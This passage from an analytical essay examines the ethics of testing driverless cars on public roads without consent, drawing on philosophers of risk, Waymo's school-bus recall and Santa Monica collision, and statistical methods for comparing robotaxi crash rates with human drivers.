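Some San Francisco residents made the consent objection. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, received public comments on whether companies should be allowed to charge for driverless rides in the city. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 of these comments, sent between February 2020 and August 2023.

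One resident wrote that "these companies are using us all as guinea pigs". Another objected to being "an unwilling participant in their beta testing on our public streets". A third complained that residents who had been put at risk would get "zero compensation" if the cars ever became safe, while the companies kept the profits. Many comments described everyday encounters, such as near misses on crossings and a bus stuck for 20 minutes behind a stationary car. Several pedestrians and cyclists disliked having no driver to make eye contact with.

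Other residents welcomed the cars. One cyclist who had been hit by human drivers several times felt much safer around the driverless cars. Another resident was sceptical at first but had since taken about fifty trips.

The comments do not show how common each view was, because they came from people who chose to write to a regulator. Few of the writers reported having ridden in the cars. Nordhoff also set out to study resistance, so opposition gets most of the attention. The quotations are better evidence than the counts of how often each theme came up, which Nordhoff made with software that counted a sentence if it contained at least two keywords from a list. The software found 25 sentences, out of 2,283, about the lack of public involvement, but the keywords for that theme included "oppose", "rich" and "corporations", so a sentence could count without mentioning consent. It also found only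 one sentence on the cars' safety benefits, although Nordhoff quotes eight supportive comments.

By 2023 the companies were seeking to expand a paid service, which is deployment rather than testing. The residents who complained of being guinea pigs evidently saw little difference. The commission would have learned more about public opinion from a representative poll, but a poll could not have settled the objection. If each person has a claim not to be put at risk without agreeing, a majority cannot give up that claim for everyone else.

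### Experiments without consent are common

Kaufman (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, rejects the comparison with medicine. Outside medicine and universities, organisations constantly experiment on people without asking them. Websites show different versions of a page to different visitors, shops try out products in test markets, and the delivery company UPS learned from experiments that its drivers saved time by avoiding left turns. Kaufman proposes that if doing A and doing B are each acceptable, then so is running an experiment to compare them.

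Kaufman thinks notorious experiments were wrong because they harmed people. Doctors should not leave syphilis untreated, whether or not they are collecting data. On this view, Uber was wrong to put a car on public streets when it could not reliably recognise pedestrians or anticipate jaywalkers, and did not brake to soften a collision. The car was nowhere near ready, and calling the drive an experiment did not change how wrong it was.

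This reply is serious because it explains why nobody minds most experiments, and it focuses on something a developer can control. But the doctors in the Tuskegee study also wronged the men by deceiving them, which took away their chance to seek treatment elsewhere. Kaufman's rule also applies only when both options are already acceptable. Before a road test, the developer often does not know whether its car drives acceptably, and finding out is part of the purpose. The rule would permit a test with a well-trained safety driver and working emergency brakes if the whole arrangement was about as safe as an ordinary car, but not a test whose safety is unknown.

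Defenders of testing can also point to risks that people already accept on the road. Learner drivers practise among people who have not agreed to it. Carmakers sell new models with faults that appear only after months of use, and recall them later. If bystanders have no right to stop learners from practising near them, it is not obvious why they should have a right to stop Waymo from testing its cars.

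The added risk to any one person may also be tiny. Suppose that a test fleet drives a million miles a year in a city of 200,000 people, and that it is ten times as likely per mile to kill a pedestrian as a human driver is. Human drivers in the United States kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year over three trillion miles, or roughly 2.3 per billion miles. The expected number of pedestrian deaths from the tests is then:

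1 million miles × 2.3 deaths per billion miles × 10 = 0.023 deaths a year

Spread over the whole city, this is a risk of about one in nine million per person per year. The average American's yearly risk of dying as a pedestrian is about one in 50,000, so the tests would increase it by just over 0.5%. The added risk would be higher for people who live on the test routes, but probably lower than the risk they accept by moving to a busier street.

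### Why a right against all risk is impossible

A strict right not to be exposed to a risk of death would forbid almost everything people do, because almost all of it puts somebody else at some risk. Driving to work slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, and so does heating a house with coal. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. It matters here because, if people have a right not to be killed, it is natural to extend that right to the risk of death.

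Requiring consent does not solve the problem. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that everyone in a town would then have a veto over everyone else's driving. People would block each other until nobody could do anything.

Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two solutions to this problem. One is to set a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate a person's rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already noted that traditional theories of rights treat the theft of even a pin as a violation, so they offer no principled way to decide how small a risk must be before it stops counting. The other is to accept that rights are not absolute, so a person may sometimes expose others to risk but may owe them something in return, such as compensation.

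Adding up the risks and benefits avoids paralysis, but it ignores how the risks are shared out. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a risk of one in a thousand each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends in the repairman and 10 if the manager releases the gas. Someone who looks only at totals must send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

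Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what can override it. He tries a series of rules, each of which corrects a fault in the one before:

1. *The benefits outweigh the risk, whoever receives them.* This lets one person suffer for another's gain.
2. *The exposed person's own benefits outweigh the risk.* This would stop most driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's trip.
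3. *Alternatively, several people expose each other to the same risk, and the exposed person gains overall from the arrangement.* This permits driving, because I may endanger you on the road if you may endanger me. But it does not let people exchange different kinds of risk, such as the pollution from two factories that make different goods.
4. *The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.* This permits such exchanges, but also a society in which one class does all the dangerous jobs and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
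5. *The system is also equitable, so that the exposed person gets a fair share of its advantages.* Hansson provisionally settles on this rule.

The risk that learner drivers impose on others is largely reciprocal. Most adults in a country like the United States were once learners, and even people who never drive depend on bus drivers, ambulance crews and delivery workers who had to learn to drive. Road testing by a company is less reciprocal, since pedestrians in Tempe, where Uber tested its cars, did not impose a similar risk on the company's engineers.

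Whether a test programme is fair depends on what the people nearby get from it. Phoenix residents lived with Waymo's test cars for years, but they were also among the first people in the world who could hail a driverless car, and if Waymo's safety figures are right, their streets are now somewhat safer. Uber, by contrast, sold its self-driving unit in 2020 without ever opening a driverless service, so the people of Tempe bore the risk of its tests and got very little from them.

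A fair share also has to reach people who cannot easily use the service. One older San Francisco resident told the regulator they could not ride without someone to help them get in and fasten the seat belt. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a fair system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

Under Hansson's rule, a company must also be able to explain to the particular person on the crossing why the arrangement is fair to her, even if it has shown that the benefits to society exceed the risks. The rule is too general to determine how many miles a company may test or how well its cars must drive, and Hansson presents it as preliminary.

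### Can a government agree on everyone's behalf?

Elected authorities are the obvious choice to decide whether a test programme is fair, because they already decide how much danger road users may impose on each other when they set speed limits and license drivers. Nobody expects a state to get every pedestrian's consent before it raises a speed limit.

Medicine offers a stricter model. Researchers comparing treatments for cardiac arrest cannot ask an unconscious patient for permission. Under the federal emergency-research waiver, an independent board reviews each study and can let it proceed without individual consent. The researchers must first consult representatives of the community where the study will take place, and must publish adequate information about the results afterwards.

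Goedicke and colleagues argue that approval by public authorities gives road tests many of the same safeguards. That depends heavily on the kind of approval. The table compares the main conditions of the Food and Drug Administration's version of the waiver with those of California's permit system before its 2026 revision and of the 2015 executive order in which Arizona's governor welcomed test cars.

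| Condition of the waiver | California's permits | Arizona's 2015 order |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent is not feasible | Met | Met |
| The people exposed may benefit directly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| An independent body approves each study | Partly: the state approved each company | Not met |
| Researchers consult the community | Partly: the state took public comments on its rules | Not met |
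| The public learns about the study and its results | Partly: companies reported crashes and disengagements | Not met |
| An independent committee monitors the data | Not met | Not met |

California's permits partly meet some of the conditions, while the Arizona order meets almost none. Neither easily meets the requirement of direct benefit. The waiver covers patients whose lives are in danger and for whom existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment must have some prospect of helping them. A healthy person crossing the road has no such need for a test car. She benefits directly only if it is safer than the car that would otherwise have been there, which the developer has yet to show.

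A defender of the Arizona order could say that medical rules are the wrong standard for a governor, because voters can remove a governor whose policies they dislike. Arizona's voters re-elected theirs in November 2018, eight months after Herzberg's death. But voters weigh many issues in an election, and they can judge a test programme only if they know what has happened in it.

It is also unclear whether the city or the state should speak for the people exposed. San Francisco's transport and fire officials urged the state in 2023 to limit the expansion of driverless taxis, after the cars had blocked buses and fire engines. The state commission approved the expansion anyway.

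### Data in return for risk

A government that agrees to testing on its citizens' behalf needs the information that a good researcher would give a volunteer. Goedicke and colleagues therefore propose that companies share their test data, to inform the authorities and to give the public something in return for the risk.

How much data a company shared would depend on the event. During normal driving, it would share enough to show how its cars interact with other road users, along with by-products such as pedestrian counts and pothole locations. After a disengagement, it would share enough detail for other developers to recreate the situation and check their own software against it. After a collision, it would share as much as possible. Reports on disengagements and collisions would be due within a week or two. An independent body would manage the data, as the non-profit MITRE does for American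 aviation safety, and could leave out passengers' names and destinations.

The authorities that Goedicke and colleagues studied got much less than this. Sweden let applicants choose their own criteria for sufficient safety and gave them a year to report an incident. In many of its disengagement reports in California, Waymo gave the cause as "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances", from which an outsider can learn almost nothing. Singapore was stricter, confining tests to a set area and requiring every car to carry a data recorder that used a government-approved format.

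Companies would lose some of their competitive advantage by sharing data, as Goedicke and colleagues admit, and might be less willing to pay for tests. Sharing would do most for beneficence and justice, because other developers could avoid known dangers and the public would get something back early. It would do less for respect for persons, because even if Uber had published everything it knew, Herzberg would still have had no practical way to refuse. Goedicke and colleagues therefore call data sharing an imperfect proxy for consent.

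Some of the most vocal critics of testing without consent would settle for such an arrangement. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, writing in Automotive Testing Technology International four months after Herzberg's death, accused developers of turning the public into "human guinea pigs". He wanted to ban general deployment until enforceable safety standards were in place, but would have allowed tests with a driver ready to take over and "complete transparency about the test programs".

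## The case for testing only under conditions

Many safety engineers and some philosophers think a road test is defensible if the developer meets certain conditions. They accept that some testing has to take place on public roads without individual consent. They don't think a lower average death rate would be enough to justify a company's conduct, and nobody can measure that rate when road tests begin. Most of the debate is about what the conditions should be.

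### Positive risk balance

The criterion they find insufficient is usually called positive risk balance. It requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 along with other rules, such as a ban on choosing victims by their personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that the car industry usually quotes the risk balance without the other rules. Waymo and its then rival Cruise both made positive risk balance their main criterion in their public statements about safety.

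The criterion is less precise than it sounds. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that a developer could count only deaths, or also injuries and property damage. It could compare its cars with all human drivers or only with sober ones. It also has to compare driving on similar roads, because a national average that includes fast rural highways is not a fair benchmark for a robotaxi confined to slow city streets.

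### What an average leaves out

Automated cars can save lives overall while shifting risk onto one group, as in Koopman's example of robotaxis and poorer pedestrians. Koopman and the law professor Widen imagine another case, in which automated cars halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. With rough American figures of 40,000 deaths a year, 7,000 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 20,000 while pedestrian deaths rose to 14,000. Deaths among everyone else would drop from 33,000 to 6,000, so people inside vehicles would get nearly all the benefit and pedestrians would bear the added risk.

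The same can happen between neighbourhoods. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The Tenderloin also gets unusually many emergency calls, so it would have more incidents even if companies spread their cars evenly. Even so, Koopman and Widen question the decision to keep testing immature cars there.

Companies can also make road users bear extra danger today in return for safety promised later, which Koopman and Widen called a "risk subsidy" in earlier work. Whether this trade looks worthwhile depends on how quickly the cars improve. The developer makes that forecast, but other people are hurt if it is wrong. A limit on present risk would protect them whatever the developer expects its cars to achieve in ten years.

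Negligent driving raises a different problem. In 2022 Tesla recalled driver assistance software it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study found that rolling stops reduced injuries overall by preventing rear-end collisions, Koopman and Widen think people would still consider the software unreasonably dangerous, because its maker had automated a breach of traffic law. If such a car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the company would face a negligence claim. A human driver who ignores a stop sign and injures someone cannot use twenty years without a crash as a defense, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to use its record that way.

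Engineers have another criterion, the "absence of unreasonable risk", which comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, engineers list the hazards, rate each one and reduce it until it seems tolerable. Koopman and Widen find several gaps in this method:

- It does not require engineers to add the hazards together or to check who bears them.
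- The ratings depend partly on whether a driver could control the situation, and a driverless car has no driver.
- ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds incomplete specifications and the limits of sensors, but it still presumes that developers will find enough of the dangerous situations before release.
- Harm means physical injury to people, so a confused robotaxi that stops in its lane and blocks a fire engine may not count.
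- Engineers usually judge safety within a stated operational design domain and rely on a human to stay inside it. A driverless car has to recognise for itself that it has left the domain. If its training data contained too few people in yellow, it may not even recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic.

Koopman and Widen would therefore redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints, where good results on one would not excuse a failure on another. The constraints could include positive risk balance, the absence of unreasonable risk, a cap on the risk to a particular group, and requirements that cars obey stop signs or leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches.

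This matches how people judge human drivers, but it leaves the hardest decisions open. Koopman and Widen say the constraints should come from "stakeholders", but they do not settle who qualifies or what to do when two groups make conflicting demands. They also acknowledge that a constraint might reduce the cars' net benefit, and possibly even net safety. They offer their definitions as the start of a discussion among safety engineers.

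### Deciding before the statistics exist

A developer that wants to remove its safety drivers can show with confidence that the car is safe enough only by driving it on a large scale, but it needs that confidence to justify doing so. Koopman and Wagner illustrate this problem with a company that has simulated 10 billion miles, recorded 100 million miles of road data to feed the simulation, and tested its cars for 10 million miles without incident.

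A hazard that occurs on average once every 100 million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 100 million miles of recordings. If there were 50 such hazards, the recordings would probably lack about 18 of them. The fleet would then meet one of those 18 roughly every 5.5 million miles, and the engineers would not have prepared it for any of them.

Koopman and Wagner propose a "positive trust balance". The developer must have good reason to expect the car to be acceptably safe at release, but may release it while still uncertain about its safety if four conditions are met.

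One condition is validation, meaning as much analysis, simulation and testing as is feasible. Another is sound engineering. The conventional parts of the software should follow established safety standards, and engineers should avoid known mistakes in machine learning, such as checking a system on the same data they used to train it.

The developer also needs to learn from how its cars perform on the road. Koopman and Wagner want it to track near misses and other early signs of trouble, and to correct the causes before anyone is hurt. They reject the traditional approach to recalls, in which a company waits for a clear pattern of crashes. Near misses are usually far more common than crashes, so engineers can learn from them sooner.

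The last requirement is a safety culture in which managers must act on what they learn. Under this requirement, a company may not set a low standard at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. The proposal therefore differs from the argument that poor early cars are acceptable if they improve quickly.

The proposal is realistic about what testing can prove, and it gives a regulator more to examine than a mileage total. Its weakness is that outsiders can't easily observe a company's culture. A company that cuts corners can describe its culture in the same terms as a careful one, and feedback protects nobody if the company learns of a danger and keeps driving. Koopman and Wagner both worked at Edge Case Research, a safety engineering company with a business interest in this kind of assurance, though the proposal would also mean extra work for its customers.

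### Van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel reached a position similar to Koopman's, but from medical ethics rather than engineering. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks on that basis. Introducing such a technology is then a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one.

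Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not yet know its effects. Once they know the effects, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Better forecasting helps only a little, because some effects will surprise everyone. Van de Poel instead proposes introducing the technology in small steps, watching what happens and adjusting.

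To determine when such an experiment is acceptable, van de Poel started with three codes of research ethics: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule. He sorted their articles under the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice, then adapted the requirements to technology, which produced 16 conditions.

| Principle | Conditions, in brief |
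|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to change or stop; containment of risk; deliberate, gradual scaling; flexibility, without locking society in; no damage to society's resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; influence for subjects over the experiment; a way to withdraw |
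| Justice | Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people; fair sharing of hazards and benefits; reversible harm, or else compensation |

Doctors must show that the expected benefits of a medical trial outweigh its risks, but van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can calculate the balance for a technology whose effects are unknown. Van de Poel also rejects individual vetoes, as Hansson does, and so replaces individual consent with collective approval. Since a majority could sacrifice a minority, the remaining conditions on autonomy and justice protect the people who bear the risk.

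Van de Poel treats the conditions as duties that hold unless stronger moral reasons override them, and warns against using them as a checklist. A road test can therefore proceed even though bystanders can't withdraw from it. But a company could also argue that every inconvenient condition has been overridden, so the framework depends on someone independent judging that argument.

### An imagined robotaxi trial

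Suppose a company plans to start with ten cars with safety drivers in one city, move to 100 driverless cars in a single district, and finish with 2,000 driverless cars across the city. Each car with a safety driver covers 100 miles a day, and each driverless car covers 150. The software has a fault that causes a dangerous manoeuvre once every 100,000 miles.

| Stage | Miles a day | How often the fault appears |
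|---|---|---|
| 10 cars with safety drivers | 1,000 | About every three months |
| 100 driverless cars | 15,000 | About once a week |
| 2,000 driverless cars | 300,000 | Three times a day |

The software is no worse per mile at the end than at the beginning, but the public encounters the fault about 300 times as often. Gradual scaling gives the company a chance to find the fault at the second stage, before it happens daily. Staying at ten cars for ever would also be a poor choice, since engineers might wait months to see the fault once.

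Before a company tests on public roads, van de Poel's conditions require it to use other reasonable ways of learning. It should be able to name the questions that simulation, closed tracks and recordings from human-driven cars have left unanswered. A specific question, such as how cyclists react when the car waits at a narrow gap, is a much better reason to test on a street than a general need for more miles.

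The company could limit the risk by starting on slow roads, keeping the base car's automatic emergency braking switched on and avoiding schools when pupils arrive and leave. Removing the safety driver takes away the main protection, so the company should decide in advance what evidence would justify it. Koopman and Wagner warn that test miles are weaker evidence if engineers changed the software partway through or sent the cars mainly down easy roads.

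Stopping also becomes harder as the fleet grows. A safety driver can stop one car by pressing the brake, but a driverless fleet needs a central way to withdraw cars from a street, a district or the whole city, and the cars need somewhere safe to go. In 2023 a group of robotaxis got stuck in San Francisco when a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the phone network. A company may also become less willing to pause, because once it has 2,000 cars it has customers and investors who would lose out. It would do better to agree, while it still has ten cars, on which events will trigger a pause.

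An elected council, or an agency answerable to elected politicians, should approve the trial. It should decide again before the company removes the safety drivers, because approving ten supervised cars doesn't mean approving 2,000 driverless ones. The company's own safety board can't give this approval, however expert its members are.

A fair trial would not do most of its early testing in a poor district and then open the service in a rich one. The people who lived with the test cars, including those who use wheelchairs, should be among the first to get rides, and anyone the cars injure should get compensation without a long lawsuit. Residents still could not opt out of the trial, but the city could publish the routes and keep some streets free of test cars for people who want to avoid them.

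After enough miles, ordinary city driving would no longer be experimental in van de Poel's sense, but some parts of driving might be. He makes this point about nuclear power, which had been in use for over fifty years when people still had little experience of storing its waste. Similarly, Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles when they began to have trouble with school buses.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

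Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began slowing or stopping for these buses and then driving on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. It wrongly put the sensible rule against blocking buses ahead of the equally sensible rule to wait for school buses.

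Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, three days before the first related police citation. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The Austin school district had meanwhile recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one, a student was still in the road, according to the district's letter, which The Robot Report quotes. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that an update would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally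 passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the November fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot regulate, examined a case from 12 January 2026. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The November fix, a change to the software's priorities, could not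 have corrected that answer, so it did not cover every way the cars could fail.

Two days later another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March. In January, Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine such incidents since May 2025.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according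 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

These failures support the claim that averages are not enough. Waymo reported no collision in any of them, so a comparison of crash rates would leave them out. But the cars were repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children who may run into the road after getting off a bus, and waiting for an injury to reveal the problem would have been indefensible.

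Waymo also did part of what Koopman and Wagner recommend by finding the fault through monitoring and correcting it outside its normal release schedule. It did less well on van de Poel's condition that a developer be willing to stop. The school district had asked for a pause limited to certain places and hours, and five passings after a promised fix were a good reason to agree.

### The child in Santa Monica

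On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the street between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. It hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

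Waymo argued that its car did better than a human driver would have. The car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, according to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Waymo estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California*. If the model is right, the car's faster braking may have spared her a much worse injury.

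That comparison concerns what happened after the girl appeared. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car had shown appropriate caution beforehand, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was probably over that limit moments before, though the NTSB has not found this.

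If the car had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard, it might not have touched the girl. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance a car needs to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph is enough for it to stop completely from any speed below about 16 mph. This calculation is simplified, because a slower car would also have met the girl at a different moment, but a cautious human driver might well have been going more slowly past a line of parents dropping off children.

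Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. The collision is weaker evidence against relying on averages than the school bus cases are, because any driver can hit a child who runs out from behind an SUV, and one minor injury does not establish a pattern. But the collision does show that a company can be right about how its car reacted and still have to answer for how the car approached the danger.

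### Would refusing a safer fleet hurt more people?

Defenders of Waymo can reply that taking robotaxis off the road also hurts people. The company said at the time of the recall that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If that is even roughly right, every trip that moves from a Waymo car to a human driver adds danger. Human drivers ignore school buses too, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same Austin bus. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than people are.

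This reply is strong against a general ban but much weaker against the pause that Austin requested, because the pause would stop far less driving. Suppose that human drivers would injure 20 pedestrians over the distance that a city's robotaxis cover in a year, and that the robotaxis injure five. Withdrawing the whole fleet for a year would lead to 15 more injuries if human drivers made all the same trips. Keeping the cars away from schools at the start and end of the day might affect 3 per cent of their miles, which would lead to about one extra injury every two years. The number would be higher if those miles were unusually dangerous, and lower if the restriction ended once the company had fixed the fault.

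Waymo could still be right that its cars are safer than human drivers near schools, and if so, even the narrow pause would do some harm. To check, outsiders would need to know how many stopped buses its cars had met and how many they had passed, along with the same figures for human drivers. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents in its November filing as confidential.

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect data. If a restriction makes roads less safe overall, a pedestrian hit by a human driver who replaced a withdrawn robotaxi has as serious a complaint as a child hit by the robotaxi. People who judge policies by total harm will want to drop the restriction. Others think a company is more responsible for injuries caused by a fault it knows about than for injuries it could have prevented by keeping its cars on the road.

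The reply also assumes that the fleet is already safer than human drivers. Waymo can argue this in 2026 from a long record of driverless miles, but a developer with ten test cars has no such record, and nobody yet knows whether taking those cars off the road would lead to more injuries or fewer.

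## Can a car be shown to be safe before it is on the road in numbers?

A developer with a handful of test cars would need a long time to confirm through road tests that they are safer than human drivers. Human drivers kill many people in total but very few per mile. In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A small fleet could have several times that death rate and still go years without killing anyone.

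### What a record without deaths proves

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and that its true death rate is r per mile. If deaths happen independently of each other, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−rn). Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would have given the fleet less than a 5 per cent chance of its record. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one at which the chance is exactly 5 per cent:

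e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n. The fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring that bound down to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) reached this figure in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

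Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015 without a fatal crash. By the 3/n rule, this record rules out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers.

Even a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to reach the same bound.

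Showing that self-driving cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed for three outcomes. The last column shows the miles a developer would need for an 80 per cent chance of proving an improvement if its cars really are 20 per cent better.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show cars are no worse | Miles to show that cars 20 per cent better are an improvement |
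|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers can measure injury rates much sooner. Large differences in safety also show up sooner than small ones.

The number of years in these calculations depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. Waymo drove about 92 million driverless miles in its four oldest markets in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about a year and a half. But a larger fleet shortens the wait only by exposing more people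 to cars that have not yet been shown to be safe.

### What other tests can add

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods alongside road tests, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

Engineers can repeat the same dangerous event many times on a closed track. If a car brakes for a child-sized dummy 300 times without a failure, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate in that test below about 1 per cent. The result applies only to the dummy, lighting and speed used in the test.

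Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes. However, a collection of human crashes cannot include the crashes that only software would cause, so a study of this kind estimates the deaths avoided without counting any that the software would add.

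Near misses and minor collisions are common enough to measure. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's researchers examined 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers, including collisions that simulations suggested would have happened if the driver had not taken over. They considered this enough driving to detect moderate to large differences in the frequency of minor events. To estimate deaths from such a result, an engineer has to assume that a known share of minor events would have been fatal, and that share may differ between software and human drivers.

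### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without a human driver to compare their injury rates directly with those of human drivers. The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025.

They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA under its Standing General Order. For the human benchmark, they divided the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove, limiting both to the kinds of vehicle and road Waymo uses, in the places where it operates. Crash rates vary within a city, so they gave more weight to human crashes in the areas where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of who caused them and classified each by the worst injury to anyone involved,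 inside or outside the Waymo car.

Waymo's cars had 48 crashes with a reported injury, 18 in which an airbag deployed and 2 with a suspected serious injury. All three rates were significantly lower than those for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 85 per cent, but with only two such crashes, the true reduction could have been anything from under half to nearly 100 per cent.

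The company's latest figures run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark, or 55 fewer. The number of crashes expected from human drivers follows from these two figures:

expected crashes = crashes avoided ÷ proportional reduction = 55 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 58

Waymo's cars therefore had about three. The same method gives the second and third rows of the table, and the other rows come from Waymo's own counts.

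| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
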